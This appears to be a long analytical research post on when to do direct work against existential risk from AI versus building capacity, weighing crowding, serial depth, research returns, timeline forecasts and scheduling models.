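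A small field should specialise more. With the same values, a field of 13 people or fewer should have no direct workers this year, because capacity building isn't crowded yet, while a field of 1,000 should have about 90. People also have different talents. One reader of Ord's essay pointed out that an excellent AI researcher should probably do AI research, and an excellent evangelist should build the movement. If a field is already near the best split, even a small difference in talent determines which work a person should do.

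### Why extra people add less

Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law. According to *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019), Brooks gave three reasons. New people have to learn the work, and existing staff lose time teaching them. A larger team spends more time keeping everyone informed. And some tasks can't be divided.

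Suppose ten programmers have ten weeks of work left, and their manager adds five more people. Each newcomer needs five weeks of training, does nothing useful until then, and takes up half of an experienced programmer's time. The project finishes in about 9.2 weeks instead of ten, a small return on 50% more staff. If only four weeks of work had been left, the project would have taken about 5.2, so the newcomers would have delayed it. They help only if more than seven and a half weeks of work remain, which is one and a half times the training period. For research students who need two years of training and take up the same share of experienced researchers' time, the break-even point would be three years. A field that plans to add many newcomers once a risk becomes urgent therefore has to do so some years before the danger arrives.

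The work of keeping people informed can grow faster than the team, since ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Teams avoid much of this work by splitting into groups, but then somebody has to decide what each group does and combine the results.

Researchers in separate groups may also do the same work without knowing it. *MACC* (2026), a proposal for coordinating AI agents in science, attributes this partly to the rewards for being first, which encourage researchers to keep their results to themselves. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggested that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over.

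Spreading the same labour over time reduces duplication, even if nobody coordinates it. Suppose there are 20 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will try about 8 different ideas on average, 20 will try about 13, and 40 will try about 17. But if 20 researchers work in two batches of ten, and the second batch can see and skip the ideas the first has tried, they will try about 15.

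Supervisors are scarce too. If a field has five people who can each supervise four students, a twenty-first student will learn little this year, however much money there is for stipends. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) finds that scientists' output rises less than in proportion to their number of coauthors, probably because large groups are hard to manage. This effect was weaker for star scientists, which suggests that good managers are among the scarce resources. A field can't produce more good managers this year, but it can over several years, so building capacity early reduces crowding in later work.

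Finally, the extra people may be less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, as their share of the workforce tripled. They expect the fall to stop when the share stops rising. They infer ability from earnings, which would be a poor measure for people who take a pay cut to work on existential risk. In a young field, average ability might even rise, if the first members are the people who worried earliest and more talented people join once the subject is respectable.

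### Stages that have to follow one another

Some work can't go faster however many people join. The town can send a hundred people to raise the riverbank, but each layer of clay has to settle before they add the next. This is Ord's serial depth, and it sets a minimum time for any project:

minimum time = the sum of the stages in the longest chain

A chain is a sequence of stages in which each stage needs the result of the one before. The length of a stage is the shortest time it can take, however many people work on it.

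Suppose a safety team needs one year to define the failure it wants to prevent. One group then spends two years building systems that show the failure, while another spends a year and a half working out a theory of it. Once both are finished, the team needs two years for experiments and one more to get companies to adopt the result. The project takes six years, because the longest chain of steps runs through the test systems (1 + 2 + 2 + 1). Extra theorists wouldn't shorten it. If extra engineers halved the time needed to build the test systems, the project would still take five and a half years, because the experiments would then have to wait for the theory.

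AI experiments also have serial depth, because training a model involves computations that have to wait for earlier ones (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). More chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but shortening a single experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

If the danger is twelve years away, the team with the six-year project has to start by year six, but most of the field does not. Perhaps three people can define the failure, and thirty more would only get in their way. Serial depth is therefore a reason for a few people to begin early, while most of the labour can come in the later stages.

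Ord doubted that even this requires a long lead. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he wasn't sure how the benefit of an early start compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. Business may be a poor guide, since managers can often list the stages of a project in advance, while researchers may discover halfway through that they have to solve another problem first. Christiano's guess that a clean algorithmic problem usually takes researchers up to ten years also suggests a longer lead than Ord had in mind. But nobody has measured how long the chains in safety research are, so someone could justify starting almost any project today by assuming a long enough chain.

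The risk of starting the wrong chain is serious too. With the odds in the nearsightedness example, three out of four early chains turn out to be useless. Researchers can reduce this risk with fairly few people by starting several chains and dropping most of them later. At three people each, the first stages of four chains would occupy twelve people out of 100, not many more than the eight direct workers in the earlier example.

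### How much more do twice as many researchers produce?

A field's output per researcher can also fall because people tend to solve the easiest problems first. The more work they have done in total, the less the next unit adds, whenever they did it. A field can reduce crowding by spreading its work over more years, but that doesn't avoid these cumulative diminishing returns. If each year's output is the square root of that year's labour, 100 people working for one year produce 10 units, while ten people working for ten years produce about 32. If the only diminishing returns are cumulative, both groups produce the same amount.

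Economists often represent both effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at that moment and θ is a constant. The exponent λ plays the same role as in the foundation's example, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, doubling the number of researchers speeds up growth by 41% straight away. Once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers produce only half the growth rate they did before.

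Nobody has a good estimate of λ for work on existential risk, and estimates for other research vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates from economics and found an average of about 0.2, with some sign that journals had favoured certain results. The estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research effort by labour.

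Software projects give more direct evidence. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 open-source projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. After adjusting for how much members edited one another's code, they found that teams twice as large produced 22 to 30% less per member, and so 40 to 56% more in total. Researchers had disagreed about this. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), for instance, argued that open-source output can rise faster than the number of contributors. Gote and colleagues think differences in how researchers choose projects and measure productivity probably explain the conflict. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their main analysis with four different software tools and found with all four that larger teams were less productive per member.

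However, team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity. Gote and colleagues also counted anyone who had changed the code within a 42-week window as a team member. Large projects probably attract more people who make one small fix and leave, which would lower average productivity even if team members didn't slow each other down.

The square root is also plausible in theory. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, model researchers who at random moments either advance their own knowledge by one step or copy someone who knows more. Even if everyone always knows who is ahead, N researchers advance the frontier at a speed of only about √(2N ÷ π), because the more of them there are, the more of their time they spend catching up. New work makes up about 8% of their actions when there are 100 researchers and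 less than 1% when there are 10,000. If they don't know who is ahead and spend a fixed share of their time on new work, their speed has an upper limit no matter how many join. But knowledge in this model lies along a single line, so researchers can't spread out over different topics as they can in a real field.

Forecasters of AI progress also need a value for λ. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, would use 0.4 but says there is "not much evidence pinning this down". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses roughly 0.1 to 0.35 for the effect of adding labour while computing power stays the same. Its author, Thomas Kwa, describes the model's inputs as basically educated guesses. Low figures are reasonable here because the extra researchers must share the same computers.

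There is some evidence against diminishing returns. According to *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* (2020), the number of papers an institution produces rises almost exactly in proportion to its number of researchers. But larger universities usually cover more subjects, so their extra researchers aren't all working on the same problems, and the number of papers is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned from them.

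| Source | What it covers | Exponent (λ) | Extra output from twice as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* | Papers per institution | 1 | 100% |
| Gote and colleagues | Open-source code | 0.49–0.64 | 40–56% |
| Nunn and colleagues | A model of well-informed researchers | 0.5 | 41% |
| Davidson | A judgement about AI research | 0.4 | 32% |
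| METR | Guesses about AI research with fixed computing power | 0.1–0.35 | 7–27% |
| Sequeira and Neves | Published estimates in economics | 0.2 | 15% |

Without the count of papers, estimates of λ range from about 0.1 to 0.64. If late work is worth three times as much as early work, the best early share is between 5 and 23%. If it is worth ten times as much, the best early share is between 0.2 and 7%. Better estimates of λ would therefore help a field decide how much direct work to do early, but a better estimate of nearsightedness would help at least as much.

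Better estimates of λ will be hard to get. Erdil and colleagues report that economists often can't find any measure of effort that predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Even in computer chess, it isn't clear whether to count the people working on the best chess programs or everyone working on programs that play games. In a new field the narrower group can grow much faster, so the choice strongly affects the estimate.

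Trammell adds that a constant exponent can't be right for very large numbers of researchers. If λ were always 0.5, a factory could double its productivity in ten minutes by putting enough engineers on the job. He argues that a field can use only so many researchers productively at any time, and that this limit rises only as people find better ways to divide and combine their work. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than this limit has, which is probably true of existential risk too. He proposes measuring the effect of adding researchers by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. This experiment could separate crowding from the growing difficulty of the problems, though human researchers may duplicate and coordinate their work quite differently from AI agents.

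### Do early workers only take the easy problems?

In July 2014 a reader of Ord's essay argued for doing direct work soon, because the field was growing and people who worked early would therefore do a larger fraction of the total. Another reader objected that this gains nothing overall, because whoever takes the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everyone else, and the loss in what they achieve cancels the early worker's gain.

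A small example supports the objection. Suppose three researchers will each solve one problem before a known deadline, and a fourth is deciding whether to work before or after them. The four best problems are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 units, and everyone takes the best one left. The fourth researcher solves the problem worth 10 if she goes first and the one worth 7 if she goes last. Either way, all four problems get solved, for a total of 34 units, compared with 27 without her. She therefore adds 7 units whenever she works, even if she goes first and appears to add 10.

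This reasoning is correct if only the total work done by a known deadline matters and an hour adds the same amount to that total in every period. (If nobody knows the deadline, late work may miss it.) The objector also allowed an exception for fields in which earlier results lead to more work, since an early contribution then moves the whole field forward, but doubted that this form of growth applied to AI safety.

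But an hour of work adds less in a more crowded period if returns diminish within each period. Suppose four people work in an early year and 100 in a late one, and each year's output is the square root of the number of people. One more person adds 0.24 units in the early year and 0.05 in the late year, so they add nearly five times as much in the early year. Diminishing returns to total work don't change this ratio, even if they are logarithmic, because both years' output goes into the same total and a unit's value falls by the same proportion whichever year it comes from.

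If a field grows by a factor of G between two dates, crowding makes an early hour worth G^(1 − λ) times as much as a late one. This counteracts nearsightedness. In the earlier example, the field grew from 100 workers to 3,555 in twenty years, a factor of about 36. With square-root returns, an hour at the start is therefore worth about six times as much as an hour at the end. That is just enough to make up for early work being only a sixth as well aimed, as in the nearsightedness example. If early work is only a tenth as well aimed, the field would have to grow a hundredfold for crowding to make up the difference.

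These figures apply only if all the newcomers do the same work. If the original 100 people all worked in one area but the later 3,555 spread evenly over ten, each area would have only about 3.6 times as many people as the original one. An early hour would then be worth about 1.9 times as much as a late one, which would offset only a little nearsightedness. So the case for early direct work in a growing field depends partly on whether later recruits will find new problems to work on or work on the old ones.

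## What if nobody knows when the risk will arrive?

The objection that early workers just take the easy problems holds only if everyone knows when the danger will come. If nobody knows, an hour of work now has an advantage over any later hour because it helps even if the danger comes soon. Cotton-Barratt's case for early direct work combines this advantage with a second one, which is that few people will have worked on the danger if it comes soon, so an extra hour of work counts for more.

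Suppose ten people work on a risk each year, and the danger has a 10% chance of arriving after two years and a 90% chance of arriving after twenty. They will have done 20 person-years of work by the early date and 200 by the late one. With logarithmic returns, one more person-year is worth 1 ÷ 20 if the danger comes early and 1 ÷ 200 if it comes late. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.005 for the early date and 0.0045 for the late one. The early date is one-ninth as likely, but it accounts for slightly more than half the value of working this year.

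A person-year of work done now counts whether the danger comes early or late, so it is worth 0.0095 in total. The same work done in year ten counts only if the danger comes late, so it is worth 0.0045. The later work has only a 10% chance of missing the deadline, but that chance reduces its value by more than half.

The danger could come in any year. The next table compares an hour of work done one year from now with an hour done ten years from now, assuming a 5% chance each year that the danger arrives.

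| Assumptions | How many times as much the earlier hour is worth |
|---|---|
| Every hour adds the same amount | 1.6 |
| Logarithmic returns, constant field, no work done before now | 4.4 |
| Logarithmic returns, constant field, ten years of work already done | 2.3 |
| Logarithmic returns, field that has always grown by 20% a year | 8 |

These figures leave out nearsightedness, which Ord guesses makes an hour of work 7 to 10% more valuable for each year it is delayed. An hour of work done nine years later would then be 1.8 to 2.4 times as valuable. This would roughly cancel the advantage of working early in a field of constant size with ten years of work behind it, but not in a growing field.

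Cotton-Barratt mentions another reason to value work that produces results soon. Some other catastrophe, or just an unforeseen event, may ruin long preparations before anyone can use them. He also applies the argument to the choice between risks. If two risks are equally likely and equally bad, but one could occur next year and the other can't arise for thirty years, people today should prefer to work on the first.

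### Where logarithmic returns come from

The argument depends on how quickly extra work loses value. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from our ignorance of how hard a problem is. He supposes that a problem has some difficulty D, and that people solve it once they have put in D units of work. We can estimate D fairly well for some tasks, such as giving every child a laptop, but for others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, we don't know it even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test for this second kind of problem, he suggests that we should not give any tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing D.

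He then treats D as equally likely to fall in any doubling between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. If people do z units of work in total, then

chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

The chance that one more unit makes the difference is the slope of this curve:

marginal chance of success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x))

Suppose a safety problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years to solve. If the field does 100 person-years of work, it has a 25% chance of solving it, and one more person-year adds about 0.11 percentage points. If the field does 1,000 person-years, it has a 50% chance, and one more adds about 0.011 percentage points. Each doubling of the total adds 7.5 percentage points, wherever the field starts.

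The formula is not very sensitive to the worst case, and is far more sensitive to the total amount of work, z. If the problem could take up to 10 million person-years instead of 100,000, the extra person-year after 1,000 would add 0.007 points instead of 0.011, so multiplying the upper limit by a hundred removes only about a third of the value.

Cotton-Barratt also describes cases where the assumption fails, such as a problem with a long, predictable stage as well as an uncertain one. If any solution needs 1,000 person-years of routine testing, and the field can do only 200 before an early deadline, one more person-year adds nothing, and futures where the danger comes soon are hopeless rather than especially valuable. The same is true if stages that must be done in order take ten years and the danger arrives in five. The argument therefore justifies work aimed at an early date only if a short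 effort by a small field has some chance of succeeding.

AI safety is a collection of problems, but Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field should show roughly the same pattern as a single problem. Imagine a field with ten problems that take one year each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred, all equally valuable. If people start with the easiest, the first ten take 10 years of work in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each later group takes ten times as much work as the one before it and yields the same benefit.

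The logarithmic approximation works only if problems vary widely in difficulty, the harder ones aren't much more valuable, and no single discovery outweighs the rest. It is also less accurate near the beginning and end of a field. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, people work on 100 problems in parallel without knowing which are easy. When their total effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give. If real fields behave like this, the argument for early dates is somewhat weaker than the formula implies.

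### The two models of 2015

Cotton-Barratt used logarithmic returns to compare AI safety work for two possible futures. Roughly human-level AI arrives either *soon* (S), within twenty years of 2015, or *later* (L), in the five or so decades after that. He left out even later arrival because work done now would probably matter less in that case.

His first model measures only the direct value of the work:

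v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here v is the value of one more unit of work now, p is the probability of having to face the problem, and n is the relevance factor for nearsightedness. The total work that the problem will have received by the deadline, adjusted for relevance, is r. The formula divides by r because one more unit is worth less when the total is larger.

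The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If total work grows exponentially, then someone who raises today's total by 1% also raises the total at every later date by 1%. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes. The future total therefore drops out, and what matters is how much one more unit adds to the work that people have already done, h:

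v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)]

Besides relevance, the researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the other three ratios.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, soon to later | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

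With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. One more unit of work is therefore worth about three times as much if it targets AI that comes soon, even though AI is less than a quarter as likely to come soon as in the later period. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at the later period is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt chose models that he thought would err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie between them.

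The inputs are very uncertain. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest, while the growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody gave the lowest or the highest answer to every question, but Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The researchers also worked at the same institute, and the eight who estimated the probabilities had discussed them first, so their answers are not fully independent.

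Using a single best guess for total work also makes extra work look less valuable than it is. Suppose the field is equally likely to do 100 or 1,000 person-years of work. The average is 550, which would make one more person-year worth 1 ÷ 550. But the average of 1 ÷ 100 and 1 ÷ 1,000 is about 1 ÷ 182, so the extra person-year is worth about three times as much. The difference comes from the chance that the field stays small, in which case extra work is more valuable. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends averaging the reciprocals.

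The models support a more modest conclusion fairly well, that neither kind of work is thousands of times better than the other. So an unusually good opportunity aimed at one period can easily beat an ordinary one aimed at the other. The two periods also call for different work. For AI that comes later, most of the value of working now comes from attracting more people, so Cotton-Barratt thinks people should design the work to attract them. For AI that comes soon, recruiting may take too long, and people might do better to look for solutions directly, even if they have to assume a particular kind of AI.

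### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts of AI's arrival disagree, and they have changed a great deal since 2015. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November 2026, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define that arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

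Their main reason was a METR report estimating that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. If progress continued at the recent rate without accelerating further, they would expect the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

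The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI much later. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, defining AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, had a median of 2047.

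Ord falls in between. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), recorded in July, he kept that median and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

These forecasts differ partly, but surely not entirely, because they concern different thresholds. A company might have superhuman AI researchers some time before AI outperforms most professionals in every office job. The panel and Ord also made their forecasts before METR's report, so some of them may have changed their minds since.

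Most groups of forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. But 18 months is a short test, and someone who correctly predicts the next set of benchmark results could still misjudge how many more benchmarks AI has to pass before it transforms the world.

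The forecasts have also been unstable. Of the people tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after the METR report, Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while many others remained sceptical. Someone who planned her career around the latest median would have had to reverse her plans twice in two years.

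### Running the models again

To update Cotton-Barratt's models, we can let "soon" mean the twenty years after 2026 and "later" the fifty years after that. Interpolating between the panel's dates gives a probability of about 33% for the soon period and about 47% for the later one, a soon-to-later ratio of 0.7. Ord's figures give roughly 60% and 24%, a ratio of 2.5. The AI Futures Project's figures give only a minimum ratio, which is between 0.54 and 1.9 and assumes that all the probability not assigned to dates before 2028 falls after 2046. The next table keeps the 2015 medians for everything else.

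| Source of the probabilities | Soon to later | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.7 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Ord | 2.5 | 38 | 7.5 |
| AI Futures Project | at least 0.54–1.9 | at least 8–28 | at least 1.6–5.6 |

With current probabilities, both models favour work aimed at the next twenty years, even using the panel's relatively late dates. But the other factors have probably changed too. In 2015 the median estimate was that people had done three times as much work for the later period as for the soon one. If they have now done three times as much for the soon period, the growth model gives about 0.2 with the panel's probabilities and 0.8 with Ord's, and favours later work again. Nobody seems to have repeated Cotton-Barratt's survey, so the estimate of work already done most needs replacing.

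A twenty-year cut-off is also less useful than it was. Cotton-Barratt admitted that his choice was somewhat arbitrary and was meant to mark the point where people's strategies might diverge. People now disagree mostly about whether they have two years or fifteen, and both fall before the cut-off. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which makes it a quarter as likely to come in that time as afterwards. In 2015, the researchers' estimates gave about the same ratio for AI within twenty years.

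We can estimate the total-work ratio for this new cut-off from the field's growth. Ord's forecast implies that AI typically arrives after about three years if it comes within five, and after about twenty if it takes longer. Suppose the field has grown by 20% a year until now, which is within the 10 to 25% a year that Forethought gives for the effective altruism community's historical growth. If the field stops growing today, it will have done about three times as much work by year twenty as by year three. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will have done about 22 times as much. With the 2015 median of 1.5 for relevance, the direct-value ratio is 0.25 × 1.5 × 3, or about 1.1, if growth stops and 0.25 × 1.5 × 22, or about 8, if it continues.

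So direct work aimed at the next five years is worth at least as much as direct work aimed at all the years after, even though the danger is four times as likely to come later. This result depends on Ord's figure of a 1 in 5 chance that the danger comes in the next five years. If the chance is only 5%, the ratios fall to about 0.2 and 1.8, and someone who doubts that the field will keep growing should aim direct work at the longer period.

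### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should stop trying to decide whether AI will come soon or late. Well-informed people have disagreed about this for years, and they draw on evidence from so many fields that no one person can judge all of it. Someone who is sure of a narrow range of dates must assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of them are also very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was well known for expecting AI early, but Ord cites a forecast of his that gave a 10% chance that AI would take more than about 25 years to match top experts.

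That forecast also gave a 28% chance of AI arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The next term was the most likely, but a plan designed only for that term would have had a 65% chance of being for the wrong one.

Ord compares not knowing when a risk will arrive to living near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. A mayor there has to plan for both dates, not just the more convenient one. She needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts this year, and she should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, so that she doesn't waste the time if it erupts in ten years.

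How much value a slow project loses depends on how likely it is to come too late. On Ord's forecast, his five-year book keeps 80% of its value. On the panel's figures it would keep more, because the median expert's forecast implies only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. On the AI Futures Project's figures it would keep at most 35 to 65%. Ord said in the July interview that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

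However, the 80% figure is too high for direct research because it is based on the assumption that finishing in time is equally valuable whenever the danger comes. A research result that takes five years misses the futures where one more result would matter most. With the direct-value ratios for the five-year cut-off, such a result keeps about 47% of the value it would have had today if the field stays the same size, and only 11% if the field grows by 20% a year. Ord makes a related point when he says that the present neglect of direct work sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. The benefits of a book that brings people into the field, by contrast, grow with the time available, so slow projects are easier to justify when they build capacity.

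Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but he suspects that specialists may focus on that possibility too much. He sees many more calls for work suited to very short timelines than to long ones. He worries that specialists have gone from hedging against an early date to betting on it, and so neglect foundational research, new organisations and fields, and careers that lead to senior government posts. He is not sure, since nobody has a full list of what everyone is working on.

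Some readers disagreed with Ord in the online discussion. One argued that most people should still focus on the next few years, and put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader added that early AI would be riskier, that it is easier to design something for a world much like today's, and that work for short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work for long timelines is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. If that last point is right, people who prepare for the wrong date lose less when the date is too early than when it is too late. Another reader doubted that specialists hedge well even against early AI, and thought that too many people try to solve technical problems that there won't be time to solve, while too few try to slow AI down.

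Feelings about wasted work can distort the choice, apparently in both directions. Cotton-Barratt thought that fear of looking silly put people off preparing for early AI. If someone spends years preparing for a 1% chance, then 99 times out of 100 the danger doesn't arrive that early, and afterwards it will seem that it was never going to. Ord worries about people who avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI arrived before they finished. Both groups judge a decision by how they expect to feel about the result rather than by the odds when they make it.

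Ord recommends a balanced portfolio for the community as a whole, so each person can specialise. Someone who can achieve something this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. But this works only if somebody keeps track of the overall balance, because people who read the same forecast and choose separately may all plan for the same date.

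### Does it matter more to succeed at some dates than at others?

In Cotton-Barratt's models, preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever the danger comes. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in a January 2026 research note for Forethought. They compare how much good a given effort would do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They call this "leverage" and set aside the probability of each date.

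It separates two ways of doing good. The first is to reduce the risk that AI takes over, which is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good. The second is to improve that future, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. This is worth more if humanity is likely to avoid an AI takeover.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on everything above it in the table having gone well.

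| Condition for a very good future | 2027 (Taylor, MacAskill) | 2035 (Taylor, MacAskill) | 2045 (Taylor, MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
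| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Both give 2035 the highest value. On Taylor's figures the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 as in 2027, and on MacAskill's 1.54 times. They rate 2027 lower mainly because faster progress makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, and 2045 lower mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then. For 2035 against 2045 the note gives ratios of 1.93 and 1.58. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would lower the 1.93 to about 1.75.)

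If a takeover is equally likely in 2027 and 2035, these ratios imply that someone trying to prevent it should aim at 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by at least 29 to 54% more in 2027 than in 2035. For example, if she could remove one percentage point of risk in 2035, she would need to remove about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

Forethought gives different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately plausibly meet the threshold and should concentrate on the earlier dates. Funders, who would struggle to use very large sums well by 2027, should look closer to 2035. People trying to improve how the long-run future goes if humanity avoids a takeover should tentatively focus on dates around 2045. Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely if AI comes later, because society will know more and progress will probably be slower.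 Improvements to the future are then less likely to be wasted.

The advice to experienced workers depends on how much risk they could remove at each date, which the note doesn't estimate. It gives reasons on both sides: by 2035 there would be more researchers and better ideas, but also less risk left to remove and more government money spent on removing it. Taylor and MacAskill find it "plausible" that direct workers can do enough more in 2027 than in 2035 to favor the earlier date. A reader who doesn't will reach the opposite conclusion from the same table.

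The numbers in the note's table are guesses too, and the authors say they can't fully explain the reasoning behind several of them. MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last condition. The authors agree on the order of the dates, but their estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of three to five. They also say that 2027 might have ranked first if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the main contribution to be the idea that the calculation should include the value of the future.

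That seems right, and including it would change the earlier models only modestly. Dividing Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 2.6 or 2.1, while the estimates of total work alone differed by a factor of about 20.

Anyone who uses the ratios to choose a date also has to consider how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could remove two percentage points of risk if AI research is automated around 2027, and one point if it happens around 2035. If the two dates are equally likely, she should aim at 2027, because that work has a value of 2 and the 2035 work has a value of at most 1.54. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, she should aim at 2035, because the value of that work doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1, compared with 2 for 2027.

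## What do models of the whole schedule recommend?

The calculations so far have covered one or two considerations at a time. A funder planning for several decades faces all of them together: unspent money grows, finished work goes out of date, each extra dollar spent in the same year achieves less than the one before, and the danger may arrive before the funder has spent the money. A scheduling model puts each of these into an equation, and a computer then searches for the yearly spending plan with the best chance of success.

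Most of these models schedule the spending of money, which, unlike labour, can be saved. A field therefore can't read off from a recommended spending rate how many of its people should do direct work this year, though some of the reasoning behind the rate also applies to labour.

### Research, influence and an S-shaped curve

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research means the knowledge and skilled people needed to make AGI safe if developers cooperate. Influence means control over what developers do, through personal connections or laws.

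The yearly change in the stock of research, R, is

(research spending)^η × R^α − losses

Cook and Corlouer set η to 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. They set α to 0, so existing research makes new research neither cheaper nor more expensive. Research loses about 3% of its value each year. Influence fades much faster, falling by half in under three years, because the companies a funder influences may fall behind. It also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it.

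The two stocks together give a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives in a given year, then

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the level at which the chance is 50% and l sets how steeply it rises. The curve is S-shaped, which makes an important difference. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, the earliest work on a problem is the most valuable. On an S-shaped curve, extra preparedness becomes more valuable until the chance of success reaches 50%. In Cook and Corlouer's hard case, the chance would have been 4% if AGI had arrived at once, and an extra unit of preparedness adds about 6.5 times as much at 50% as it does at 4%.

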